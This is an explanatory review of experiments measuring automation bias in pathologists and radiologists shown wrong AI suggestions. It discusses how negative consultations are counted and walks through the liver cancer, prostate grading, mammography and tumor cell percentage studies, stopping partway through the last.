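# Automation bias in pathologists given wrong AI suggestions

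## What automation bias is and how it is measured in pathologists

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough against other evidence. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, in which people doing simulated flight tasks often followed a computer's advice even when it was wrong. In pathology, the diagnosis of disease by examining tissue, laboratories have begun to run AI software on scanned slides. The software makes mistakes, and a pathologist who would have made the correct diagnosis alone may follow a wrong suggestion instead. A few experiments, the earliest from 2020, have tried to measure how often this happens. Their figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted as following a wrong suggestion and which cases they included in the denominator.

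### The slide and the software's output

Technicians cut tissue from a biopsy or an operation into very thin sections and stain them, usually with hematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. A scanner converts the glass slide into an image, which the pathologist examines on a screen, from an overview of the tissue down to single nuclei. The pathologist may have to decide whether cancer is present, which type it is, or what grade it has (how aggressive the cells look).

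Some tasks require pathologists to estimate a number, such as tumor cell percentage, which is the share of all cells in a tissue area that are tumor cells. They usually estimate it by eye. Certain molecular tests need a minimum amount of tumor DNA to work properly. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that an estimate that wrongly puts a sample above the minimum can lead doctors to trust a test result they should doubt and to choose the wrong treatment.

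AI software may display a class ("carcinoma" or "benign"), a grade or a percentage. It may also lay a heatmap over the image, with colors marking the regions the model scores as suspicious. Some displays add a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct.

These forms differ in how easily a pathologist can check them. A colored region shows the pathologist where to look. A bare "35%", which the software has computed from hundreds or thousands of detected cells, is much harder to verify without counting the cells again. That difference probably matters for automation bias. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, typically a diagnostic one in which the automated output was hard to verify. The prevailing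 view in human factors research had been that the bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. Estimating a tumor cell percentage fits the description of a diagnostic task with hard-to-verify output well.

### Errors of commission and omission

People make a commission error when they act on wrong automated advice, such as when a pathologist reports cancer because the software labeled a benign gland as cancer. They make an omission error when they miss something because the automated system failed to flag it, such as when a pathologist scrolls past a small patch of tumor that the heatmap left uncolored.

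AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of the second kind of error in breast X-rays. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which is consistent with a missing AI mark cutting their search short.

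Omission and commission errors are hard to tell apart when software gives a result for every slide. A pathologist who reports a carcinoma as benign because the software labelled it benign has both followed wrong advice and missed something the software failed to flag. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), which is built around a systematic review, classifies such cases as omission errors. Rosbach and colleagues use "commission error" for any case in which wrong output leads a pathologist to abandon a correct judgment, whichever direction the mistake takes.

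### The grid of outcomes

To detect automation bias in a single case, a researcher needs to know the pathologist's judgment without AI, the AI's suggestion, and the pathologist's conclusion after seeing it. The researcher also needs a reference answer, the diagnosis or value that the study treats as correct, which usually comes from experts or annotated cell counts. An AI suggestion is wrong if it disagrees with the reference answer. Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases. In the studies used here, they judge cases with and without AI.

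| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First judgment right** | The reader normally stays right, and nothing reveals how much the advice counted. | The reader keeps the right answer, or gives it up for a wrong one: a **negative consultation**. |
| **First judgment wrong** | The reader corrects the mistake, a **positive consultation**, or dismisses good advice. | The reader usually stays wrong. A suggestion that resembles the reader's own mistake can strengthen it: **false confirmation**. |

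Automation bias shows when a reader who first answered correctly sees a wrong suggestion and switches to it. Goddard calls these switches negative consultations and considers them the clearest measure of the bias, because a reader whose first answer already matched the wrong advice did not change it.

Looser methods of measuring automation bias also count mistakes that readers would have made without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, counted a resident's answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion.

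Counting negative consultations can overestimate automation bias. Pathologists who read a slide twice do not always agree with themselves, so they will change some right answers to wrong ones even without AI. Researchers could measure how many by having a comparison group read the slides twice without AI. Goddard notes that the studies in her review often reported negative consultations only incidentally, without controlling for such effects.

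How much random changes of mind affect the measurement depends on when researchers collect the two judgments. Goddard, in an experiment with general practitioners, asked for a prescription, displayed the advice and asked again straight away. Rosbach and colleagues had participants read the slides alone, then read them again with AI after a two-week washout period, a gap meant to let them forget their first answers. The immediate design leaves less room for random changes of mind, but the reader has just committed to an answer and may be reluctant to drop it. The washout design is noisier but closer to a workplace where the AI output is already on the screen when the pathologist opens the slide.

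When pathologists estimate percentages, hardly any estimate matches the reference answer exactly, so researchers have to set a cutoff for what counts as correct. Rosbach and colleagues used 25%, the tumor share that direct DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference answer. If the reference answer is 40%, a change from 27% to 24% after a low AI suggestion counts as a negative consultation, while a much larger change from 60% to 26% does not.

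Some analyses also measure how far a pathologist's estimate moves toward the AI's value. This pull toward a value one has seen, whether or not it is accurate, is called anchoring. A reliance score expresses the movement as a number from 0 (the pathologist ignored the AI's value) to 1 (the pathologist adopted it).

### Which cases to divide by

The same count of negative consultations can give rates that differ tenfold, depending on the denominator. The following numbers are invented.

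Twenty pathologists each judge 50 slides with AI, for a total of 1,000 judgments. The AI is wrong in 150 of them. In 100 of those 150, the pathologist's first judgment was right. In 40 of those 100, the pathologist switches to the wrong answer.

| Invented example: 40 negative consultations, divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| all 1,000 assisted judgments | 4% |
| the 150 judgments with a wrong suggestion | 27% |
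| the 100 judgments in which a correct reader met a wrong suggestion | 40% |

A hospital can use the 4% figure to estimate how many new errors this software would cause on these slides, while the 40% figure measures how readily a pathologist gives up a right answer.

A worse program might be wrong in 300 of the 1,000 judgments, including 200 that the pathologists had initially got right. If they abandon their correct answers at the same rate as before, they produce 80 negative consultations. The rate over all judgments doubles to 8%, although the pathologists are no more likely to accept wrong advice. A low rate over all judgments can therefore mean that readers resisted wrong advice or that they seldom received any.

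The error rate in Goddard's own experiment also depends on which cases are counted. Twenty-six general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients and received wrong advice in 30% of the cases. They changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one 27 times, which is 5.2% of all 520 cases and 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. About half of all first prescriptions were correct. If the same was true among those 156, doctors received wrong advice after writing a correct prescription about 78 times, and switched to an incorrect one in roughly a third of those cases. The advice still helped overall, as doctors corrected 68 wrong prescriptions and accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

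The best-known figure for pathologists, the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues reported in 2024, has all assisted estimates as its denominator.

### Earlier figures from medicine

Two numbers from older medical research recur in the pathology papers, and they measure different things.

Goddard's review selected 74 of 13,821 papers, covering health care, aviation and other fields. Four of the medical studies, similar in design, reported negative consultations, in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after using the system. These made up 6%, 7%, 8% and 11% of cases. The 6% comes from a 1999 test of two programs that proposed diagnoses to doctors, in which another 12% of cases gained a correct diagnosis. In the 7% study, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% before they used the system to 50% afterwards.

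Rosbach and colleagues say their 7% agrees with earlier research because it is close to this range. The match is weak evidence, because each rate is a share of all cases and so depends on how often the advice was wrong. Goddard points out that the four older papers did not discuss how reliable their systems were. Those systems were also text-based, and the doctors in the 11% study chose which electronic information sources to consult, which is quite different from seeing software's verdict on a slide.

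The other number is a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision under wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the 28 participants in the 2024 paper, credits it to Lyell and Coiera, but the calculation appears five years earlier in Goddard's thesis. Goddard pooled four studies that compared clinicians given erroneous computer output with clinicians who worked without it. Three studies were about reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and the fourth was about ordering drug infusions. The clinicians went wrong in 231 of 427 instances with the erroneous output and in 172 of 407 without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

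That 26% is a relative increase. In absolute terms, errors rose from about 42% to 54%, and the high starting point suggests that the tasks were already hard. About 58% of the answers were correct without the computer, and its erroneous output reduced the number of correct answers by about a fifth. Like the 40% in the invented example, this figure describes what happens when the advice is wrong, not how often it is wrong.

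A comparison group shows how many mistakes clinicians make even without a wrong AI suggestion, but comparing groups cannot identify the individual cases in which a clinician abandoned a correct answer. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies of automation bias reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control condition.

### Where the suggestions come from

The experiments also differ in the source of the wrong suggestions. Some researchers write the errors themselves and present them as AI output, which lets them control the number, size and direction of the errors. They can show every reader the same errors, and enough of them for statistical analysis. They can also give half of the readers correct advice on a case and the other half wrong advice, which separates the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case. Studies with invented errors cannot measure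 how often a real program would mislead readers, and the invented errors may be more or less believable than real ones.

Rosbach and colleagues used a real model to see how participants reacted to realistic inaccuracies. They trained it on one set of breast cancer images and applied it to slides from three sets. The model detected cells very accurately on about half of the slides and made many errors on some of the others. Most of the pathology studies have also used a model's natural errors.

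The drawback is that researchers can't choose which errors the model makes. A model tends to fail on ambiguous tissue, which pathologists also find difficult. Many of their first judgments in those cases will already be wrong, which leaves few correct ones that a wrong suggestion could lead them to change.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists on real AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They searched the records of a clinic that used a commercial program for finding aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, and picked ten scans with at least one false alarm and ten with only correct findings. The program's false alarms marked harmless features of the vessels, such as loops and small branches. Nine radiologists read all 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart.

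The three least experienced readers rated the vessels that the AI falsely flagged as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The AI's errors were real, but Kim and colleagues chose half of the scans because they contained such errors, so the frequency of errors was artificial and the results cannot give a rate for routine work. The reference answers relied largely on agreement between two senior neuroradiologists, because only one of the 20 patients had a catheter angiogram, the standard test.

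A few studies simulate advice that is always correct. These studies can measure how many mistakes good advice would fix, how much time it might save and how far readers move toward it. They cannot measure negative consultations, because none of the advice is wrong. A reader who accepts every suggestion without checking it scores as well as one who checks each suggestion and agrees.

### A planted-error experiment in mammography

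The clearest example of a study that plants wrong suggestions comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer and guides the next step in care. The radiologists believed an AI system was helping them. The researchers attached the correct category to each of the first ten mammograms and a wrong category to 12 of the next 40. Readers could also switch a heatmap on and off, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

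Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the average time each group had spent reading mammograms. Those averages appear here beside the accuracy figures from Dratsch and colleagues.

| Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
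| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists of different experience levels performed almost equally well when the suggested category was right. When it was wrong, as it was for 12 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists rated between two and three correctly on average, and very experienced ones between five and six. The inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high, a mistake that sends healthy women for further tests. They rated the supposed AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

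The set-up favored these dramatic figures. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the system began to fail, which taught them to trust it. Kim and colleagues similarly showed readers five correct examples before the first session. The very experienced group had only five readers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats findings from a single study or a simulated reading experiment as grounds for a hypothesis and concludes that they do not establish how large the harm is.

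A more basic limit is that the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI. Their unaided judgments are unknown, so the experiment can't fill in the grid of outcomes or count negative consultations. Some of the wrong ratings would have been wrong anyway. The accuracy of about 80% with correct suggestions can't stand in for unaided accuracy, because those suggestions may have raised it. The fall of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers is the difference between their accuracy with correct suggestions and with wrong ones. If the correct suggestions did no harm and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest, the wrong suggestions lowered these readers' accuracy by at most 60 points compared with reading alone.

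## The first reader studies, 2020 to 2022: liver and prostate cancer

The earliest of the pathology experiments, published three years before Dratsch and colleagues' study, included the unaided readings that theirs lacked. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues had 11 pathologists tell two liver cancers apart with and without a model. They analyzed the cases in which the model was right separately from those in which it was wrong. Two experiments on prostate cancer followed within about two years and had more readers, but they provide little evidence about wrong suggestions, because one pooled the results for the tool's right and wrong grades and the other apparently showed participants only correct grades.

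### Eleven pathologists and two liver cancers

Hepatocellular carcinoma, which grows from the liver's main working cells, makes up about 70% of cancers that start in the liver. Cholangiocarcinoma, which grows from the bile ducts, makes up about 15%. Doctors need to know which one a patient has, because a liver transplant is a common treatment for hepatocellular carcinoma but often not an option for cholangiocarcinoma. The two can look alike, even to specialists, on a slide with only the routine stain.

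Kiani and colleagues trained their model on image patches from 20 slides. It classified 23 of 26 validation slides correctly, an accuracy of 0.885. On the 80 Stanford slides that the pathologists read, half from each type of liver cancer, its accuracy was 0.842. The model never analyzed a whole slide. Instead, the pathologist cropped one or more patches of tumor and uploaded them, and within seconds the screen showed a probability for each cancer and a heatmap. Pathologists who picked different patches from the same slide could get different predictions, so the 0.842 is an average over the 11 pathologists.

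Every pathologist read all 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart. They had the assistant for half of the slides in the first session and for the other half in the second. This crossover spreads any benefit from having seen a slide before over both the assisted and the unassisted readings. Before each session the pathologists practiced on four other slides whose diagnoses they knew. They worked without the clinical history, scans, blood results and extra stains that they would normally consult, so they had little except the model to check a first impression against. The reference answers did draw on all of that material, because a liver specialist confirmed each original diagnosis against the patient's records and stained slides.

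The group ranged from residents to a specialist with 35 years of practice.

| Pathologists | Correct without the assistant | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gastrointestinal specialists | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| 3 specialists in other fields | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| 3 trainees | 85.8% | 89.6% |
| 2 others, one year into independent practice | 96.9% | 93.1% |
| All 11 | 89.8% | 91.4% |

The pathologists made 804 correct diagnoses in all 880 assisted readings, against 790 without the assistant. Kiani and colleagues compared the odds of a correct diagnosis (correct readings divided by incorrect ones) with and without help. The odds ratio was 1.281, where 1 would mean no difference. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.882 to 1.862, so the gain could easily be chance (p = 0.184).

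They also report a significant improvement (odds ratio 1.499, p = 0.045) for the nine pathologists who fit one of the first three groups. This result deserves less weight than the one for all 11, because it excludes the two pathologists in the only group that did worse with the assistant. Their correct readings fell from 155 out of 160 to 149. They had been the most accurate group without the assistant, so they had the most to lose from a model that was wrong on about one slide in six. The drop could just as well be chance, since it amounts to six readings by two people.

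### What right and wrong predictions did

The small average change combines two large effects in opposite directions. When the model was right, pathologists using it had about 4.3 times the odds of a correct diagnosis as they had without it (odds ratio 4.289, 95% confidence interval 2.360 to 7.794). When it was wrong, they had about a quarter of the odds (0.253, 0.126 to 0.507). Kiani and colleagues found both effects at every level of experience, including among the liver specialists, and at every level of case difficulty.

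For these two numbers, Kiani and colleagues compared the 139 assisted readings in which the model's prediction was wrong with the same pathologists' unassisted readings of the same slides. Slide difficulty therefore can't explain the drop, though it is the usual problem with studies that rely on a model's natural errors.

The paper's totals and confidence intervals are enough to work out the counts behind the odds ratio of 0.253, which are easier to interpret. The pathologists made the correct diagnosis in 725 of 741 readings (98%) when the model's prediction was right, and in 79 of 139 (57%) when it was wrong. So they went against the model's wrong predictions somewhat more often than they followed them.

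Kiani and colleagues do not report the percentage of those 139 cases that the pathologists got right when they worked alone. Taken at face value, the odds ratio implies about 84%. Odds ratios from this type of statistical model are usually more extreme than ones calculated from pooled totals, so the true figure was probably somewhat lower. If it was 80%, the pathologists would have made 111 correct diagnoses alone and 79 with the wrong prediction in front of them, a net loss of 32. That is 3.6% of all 880 assisted readings, 23% of the readings with a wrong prediction, and 29% of those the pathologists would have got right alone.

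The number of negative consultations was probably higher than the net loss, since some pathologists will have corrected a wrong diagnosis despite the bad advice. Kiani and colleagues published the data behind their analysis but did not report the number of negative consultations. The 2024 experiment on tumor cell percentage did report it.

The pathologists made 90 errors without the assistant and 76 with it. Of those 76, 60 came in readings where the model was also wrong. On the same assumption of 80% unaided accuracy, only about 28 of the 90 unassisted errors fell in those cases. The assistant may have slightly reduced the number of mistakes, but the remaining ones coincided much more with the model's own. That overlap should matter more than the average to a hospital that relies on pathologists to catch the software's errors.

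The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the pathologists chose the patches, so their own judgment influenced what the model predicted. A pathologist who misread a slide during the assisted session might have cropped an unrepresentative area, which could have led the model to a wrong prediction too. That prediction would then look like the cause of a mistake the pathologist was already making, and the harm would look larger than it was. Comparing the reading with the same pathologist's other reading of that slide does not remove this problem if the pathologist misread the slide only in the assisted session.

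Kiani and colleagues suggest that the pathologists may have chosen patches carelessly when they thought the diagnosis was obvious, since they had to upload one anyway. This would have had the opposite effect, because some of the model's wrong predictions would then have been on slides where nobody was likely to be misled. The published results don't show which effect mattered more.

The analysis also treats all wrong predictions alike. The pathologists saw a probability, and the researchers counted the model as wrong whenever it gave the incorrect cancer more than 50%, even though 52% is much weaker advice than 98%. If many of the wrong predictions were close to 50%, the average effect would understate how much a confident mistake sways pathologists.

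### Hard slides and easier ones

Kiani and colleagues used tumor grade as a rough measure of difficulty. Grade 3 tumors are poorly differentiated, which means their cells have lost most of the features of their original tissue that a pathologist would use to identify them. The counts in the table are calculated from the published totals and intervals.

| Slides | Correct without the assistant | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
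|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (grade 3) | 76% (84 of 110) | 94.7% (71 of 75) | 31.0% (11 of 35) |
| Easier (grades 1 and 2) | 91.7% (706 of 770) | 98.2% (654 of 666) | 65.4% (68 of 104) |

On the harder slides, the pathologists were almost always right when the model was right and mostly wrong when it was wrong. Kiani and colleagues think the pathologists may have relied on the model more for difficult cases. This is plausible, because a pathologist who can't decide between two diagnoses has more reason to defer to a second opinion than one who is sure.

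The drop from 76% to 31% does not show how much the model's wrong predictions lowered accuracy, because the 76% covers all the hard slides and the 31% covers only those on which the model failed. Those slides may be the ones that any reader would find most deceptive. With two possible diagnoses, random guessing would give 50%, so a result well below that means that something led the pathologists to the wrong answer. It could have been the model's prediction, or tissue that really did look like the other cancer to both the model and the pathologists. Kiani and colleagues did not give the unaided accuracy for those same 35 readings, which would be needed to separate the two.

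The sample is also tiny. Eleven pathologists read ten hard slides unaided, for 110 readings in all. The published confidence interval around the 31% already runs from 18.5% to 48.0%, and it treats the 35 readings as independent, which they weren't. Several pathologists probably met a wrong prediction on the same one or two slides.

### How accurate the model has to be

The same figures give a rough answer to a practical question: how often does a model have to be right before its help outweighs its harm? Call the unaided accuracy U, the accuracy with right advice R, and the accuracy with wrong advice W. If the model is right in a share p of cases, the pathologist's average accuracy with it is

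p × R + (1 − p) × W.

Help and harm balance when this equals U, which gives

p = (U − W) / (R − W).

For the harder slides that is (0.76 − 0.310) / (0.947 − 0.310), or about 71%. For the easier ones it is (0.917 − 0.654) / (0.982 − 0.654), or about 80%.

The model has to be more accurate on the easier slides because the pathologists made so few mistakes there for it to correct. Right advice raised their accuracy on these slides by 6.5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 26, so it took four right predictions to make up for one wrong one. On the harder slides the gain was about 19 points and the loss 45, so between two and three right predictions were enough.

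The model's accuracy was about 68% on the harder slides (75 of 110 readings), just under the break-even point, and 86% on the easier ones (666 of 770), above it. Accordingly, the pathologists' correct readings fell from 84 to 82 on the harder slides and rose from 706 to 722 on the easier ones. A difference of two readings is no evidence that the assistant did harm on hard cases overall, but it does suggest that the assistant brought little or no benefit on the slides where a pathologist would most want a second opinion.

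The calculation is rough mainly because it uses one unaided accuracy for all slides of a given difficulty. Slides the model gets wrong may also be harder for people. If so, the pathologists would have made more of those mistakes even without advice, and the wrong advice did less harm than the calculation suggests. They would also have done better alone on the remaining slides, so the correct advice helped less too.

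Suppose the pathologists' unaided accuracy in the cases the model got wrong was 60% on the harder slides and 80% on the easier ones. To keep the overall totals the same, their unaided accuracy in the other cases must have been 84% and about 94%. The break-even points then shift to about 73% and 76%. The model's accuracy is still below the break-even point on the harder slides and above it on the easier ones, so the pattern holds, but the exact break-even points depend on numbers that Kiani and colleagues did not publish.

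Sampling error matters at least as much. If the true accuracy with wrong advice on the harder slides were at the bottom of its confidence interval, the break-even point would be about 75%. At the top, it would be 60%.

The thresholds are also specific to this model and these pathologists. People who work with a better model may come to trust it more and check it less, which would lower W and raise the break-even point. The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, although the consequences depend on which cancer is mistaken for the other. Half of the test slides showed cholangiocarcinoma, a much larger share than in practice.

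The break-even points are lower than the pathologists' unaided accuracy, which was 92% on the easier slides and 76% on the harder ones. A model can help pathologists who are more accurate than it is, provided that it errs on different slides and they overrule it often enough. Kiani and colleagues were surprised that the pathologists seemed to do better with a model less accurate than they were.

### Prostate grading: the wrong grades are in the average

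Researchers next studied the grading of prostate cancer. Pathologists assign a Gleason score based on how far the glands have lost their normal structure, and the scores fall into five grade groups, from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. Patients with low-grade tumors can often have regular monitoring instead of surgery, so a wrong grade can lead to the wrong treatment.

In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020), 11 pathologists and three residents from eight countries graded 100 biopsies unaided. At least three months later, they used AI to grade the same 100 biopsies, mixed in with 60 they had not seen. The software showed the original image next to a copy with each malignant gland colored by Gleason pattern, along with the predicted grade group and the share of tumor with each pattern.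 Three prostate specialists had set the reference grades by consensus.

The main measure was weighted kappa, a score for agreement in which 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The readers' median agreement with the reference rose from 0.799 to 0.872, slightly above the software's 0.854. The median agreement between pairs of readers also rose, from 0.737 to 0.859.

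Bulten and colleagues included biopsies whether or not the software had graded them correctly, and nobody corrected its output by hand, so the readers must have seen wrong grades. But the results give only overall agreement, with no separate figures for the biopsies the software graded wrongly. The improvement shows that correct grades helped these readers more than wrong grades harmed them. It doesn't show how large the harm was, and neither does closer agreement between readers, because readers who all accept the same wrong grade also agree with one another.

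Fourteen readers graded 100 biopsies twice, producing up to 1,400 pairs of judgments, each with a known AI grade and a reference grade. These data are enough to count the negative consultations, in which a reader changed a correct grade to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's. Bulten and colleagues wanted to know whether assistance improves grading, which they could answer with the average.

Ten of the 14 readers had scored below the software when they worked alone, and nine of those ten improved with it. None of the four who had scored above it improved, perhaps because strong readers may sometimes have replaced a good grade with a worse one from the software. This pattern resembles the drop among the two most accurate pathologists in the liver experiment.

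These declines deserve little weight, since no reader's kappa fell by more than 0.013. The assisted reading also always came second, and people who score unusually high on one test tend to score a little lower on the next, whatever happens in between. In a further experiment with 87 biopsies from another laboratory, 11 of 12 readers improved, including at least two of the three who had done at least as well as the software alone.

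The form of the advice may have limited the harm. Most readers found the colored overlay the most useful part and the predicted grade group the least useful. An overlay lets a pathologist look at a gland marked as pattern 4 and disagree. Bulten and colleagues also point out that many of the software's errors come from ink, tissue folds and similar flaws on the slide, which people easily spot. A plausible but incorrect grade on clean tissue is probably more dangerous.

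The readers' impressions were a poor guide to how the software affected them. Eleven of the 14 said they had used its feedback, but only two expected to have scored better because of it. Nine of the 14 scored better on the second reading. If people don't notice when advice improves their answers, they may also fail to notice when it leads them into errors.

Reviews often cite this study alongside another prostate grading experiment from 2020, by Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) cite both as evidence that pathologists with AI outperform either pathologists or AI alone. They also cite Steiner and colleagues in support of teaching pathologists a tool's common errors, so that they rely on it less when it is likely to be wrong. Average performance can improve whether negative consultations are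 common or rare, so this comparison does not show how often pathologists accepted a wrong AI grade.

Wrong suggestions are harder to identify in grading studies than in the liver experiment, where patients had one cancer or the other and extra stains could usually show which. A Gleason grade is a judgment on which competent pathologists differ. According to *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, which followed a prostate tool in hospital use, general pathologists agree with one another on Gleason scores with a kappa of only about 0.4 to 0.5. When a reader changes a grade from 3 to 2 after seeing the AI's 2, and the consensus grade is 3, a study has to record a negative consultation, even though some specialists might have called it a 2. The count of wrong suggestions in grading studies will therefore include some that are only debatable.

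### An experiment in which the advice was always right

In the largest of these early experiments, reported in *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) had 116 pathologists and students each grade 12 prostate biopsies online. According to CAP Today's summary for practicing pathologists, *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022), the biopsies were divided into three sets of four. Participants graded one set without advice. For another, they saw a recommended grade and were told it came from an algorithm. For the third, they also received information about the algorithm, including its accuracy rate and how it reached its decisions.

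Participants graded 92% of the biopsies correctly with advice and 87% without, and they worked faster with it. The added information made no significant difference.

According to CAP Today, Meyer and colleagues used a mock algorithm that always displayed the correct consensus grade. If so, the experiment can't show how pathologists respond to wrong suggestions. Meyer and colleagues mention no wrong recommendations in their abstract. The preprint, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence, With and Without Information, on Pathologists’ Decisions*, describes scoring answers against a "true" grade and doesn't mention wrong advice either. Both are consistent with CAP Today's summary, but neither confirms it.

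If the advice was always right, the experiment measured reliance and could not have measured automation bias. In that case, accuracy with advice equals the share of recommendations that participants accepted, so they rejected the right grade in about 8% of assisted judgments. Without advice, they were wrong in 13%. If the sets of biopsies were equally hard, correct advice removed only about five of every 13 mistakes, and participants kept their own wrong grade in most of the cases where it could have helped, which is closer to too little reliance than too much.

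The change from 87% to 92% describes the effect more usefully than the published odds ratio. Meyer and colleagues report an odds ratio of 13.30, much larger than the 4.289 for correct predictions in the liver experiment, but the plain percentages give only about 1.7 (92/8 divided by 87/13). The preprint's statistical model adjusts for differences between participants and between images, and such models can produce much larger ratios when a few difficult images account for most of the mistakes.

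Participants also got 87% right without help, which is high for a task on which pathologists often disagree, so the biopsies may have been fairly clear examples. This high accuracy left little room for advice of any kind to make a difference, and even less for the information about the algorithm, which at best could have raised accuracy from 92% to 100%. With four biopsies per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of that information.

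There is also some doubt about who the participants were. CAP Today notes that the researchers recruited them through an open Facebook group and did not verify their credentials. The results may not apply to pathologists who sign reports and are responsible for them.

### What the experiment found about trust

Meyer and colleagues found that participants' reliance on the advice was associated with how useful they said AI is in general, but not with what they said about the tool itself.

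The finding suggests that people already have an attitude toward AI when they first use a tool, and that a few slides with the tool do little to change it. This may help explain why the accuracy rate and the description of the algorithm had so little effect. If the finding holds more widely, pathologists may not adjust their trust to the quality of each product. They ought to follow a tool with a good record on prostate biopsies and be wary of one without it, whatever they think about AI as a whole.

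The evidence is thin, however, because it is a correlation among volunteers who each saw only eight recommendations. All eight were right, so nobody saw the tool fail, which is the experience most likely to make someone distrust a particular product. The experiment also can't show that enthusiasts are more prone to automation bias. Those who relied most on the advice were right more often, and they might have rejected a bad grade as quickly as anyone else. Testing that required wrong suggestions, which later studies presented.

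Meyer and colleagues write in their abstract that pathologists seem willing to rely on AI "regardless of accuracy or explanations." Two years later, Zhu and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy, in a passage on the danger that pathologists will accept AI predictions uncritically.

The experiment does not support the conclusion that pathologists trusted inaccurate AI, although a reader of that passage would naturally draw it. The advice was correct in every case, so the researchers could not observe whether participants would trust a poor tool as much as a good one. They varied whether participants received information about the algorithm, including its accuracy rate. At most, the result indicates that this information did not detectably change how often participants followed correct advice. To find out whether pathologists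 rely on AI regardless of its accuracy, researchers would have to give them tools that differ in accuracy, including some that are often wrong.

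## The 2024 experiment on tumor cell percentage: how often correct estimates were overturned

Rosbach and colleagues gave 28 participants a real model that failed on some images, whereas the volunteers who graded prostate biopsies for Meyer and colleagues apparently saw only correct advice. The participants estimated tumor cell percentages alone and, two weeks later, estimated them again with the model's figure on the screen. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, a participant replaced a correct unaided estimate with a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion. Nobody repeated the task without AI, however, so the experiment can't show how many of those 38 changes the AI caused.

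### Why laboratories need the percentage

A tumor sample nearly always contains normal cells, and their DNA dilutes the tumor's. If 20% of the cells are tumor cells, and each carries a mutation on one of its two copies of a gene, only 10% of the copies of that gene in the sample have the mutation. A test that isn't sensitive enough will miss it. Each molecular test therefore has its own minimum share of tumor cells. Rosbach and colleagues used 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

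If a pathologist estimates that a sample with 15% tumor cells has 30%, the laboratory may run the test anyway, and the doctor may conclude from a negative result that the tumor lacks the mutation. Underestimates usually have less serious consequences, according to Rosbach and colleagues.

Smits, Kummer and colleagues (2014) report in *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* that pathologists wrongly judged samples to contain enough tumor cells in 27 of 72 observations (38%).

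One reason is that the percentage refers to the number of cells, while people tend to notice the area they cover. Tumor cells are often much larger than the immune cells around them. If a patch contains 100 tumor cells and 300 immune cells, the correct answer is 25%. But if each tumor cell covers four times the area of an immune cell, tumor cells make up 57% of the area covered by cells.

Rice reports in CAP Today that 28% of 57 laboratories estimated tumor cell percentage by area. Rice also describes a lung cancer sample that falls below a 20% minimum by cell count, though a pathologist judging by area could easily conclude that it qualifies.

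Counting the cells by hand is more accurate than estimating the percentage but takes too long for routine work. Pathologists have no standard protocol for making the estimate and get little formal training in it. Software can count thousands of cells quickly, so it is an obvious choice for the task. But a pathologist who knows that people estimate badly has little basis for overruling the software.

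### The participants, the images and the model

Rosbach and colleagues recruited participants through a professional network and verified their roles. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician staff member who routinely worked with pathology samples. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. Another three people completed the first round but not the second.

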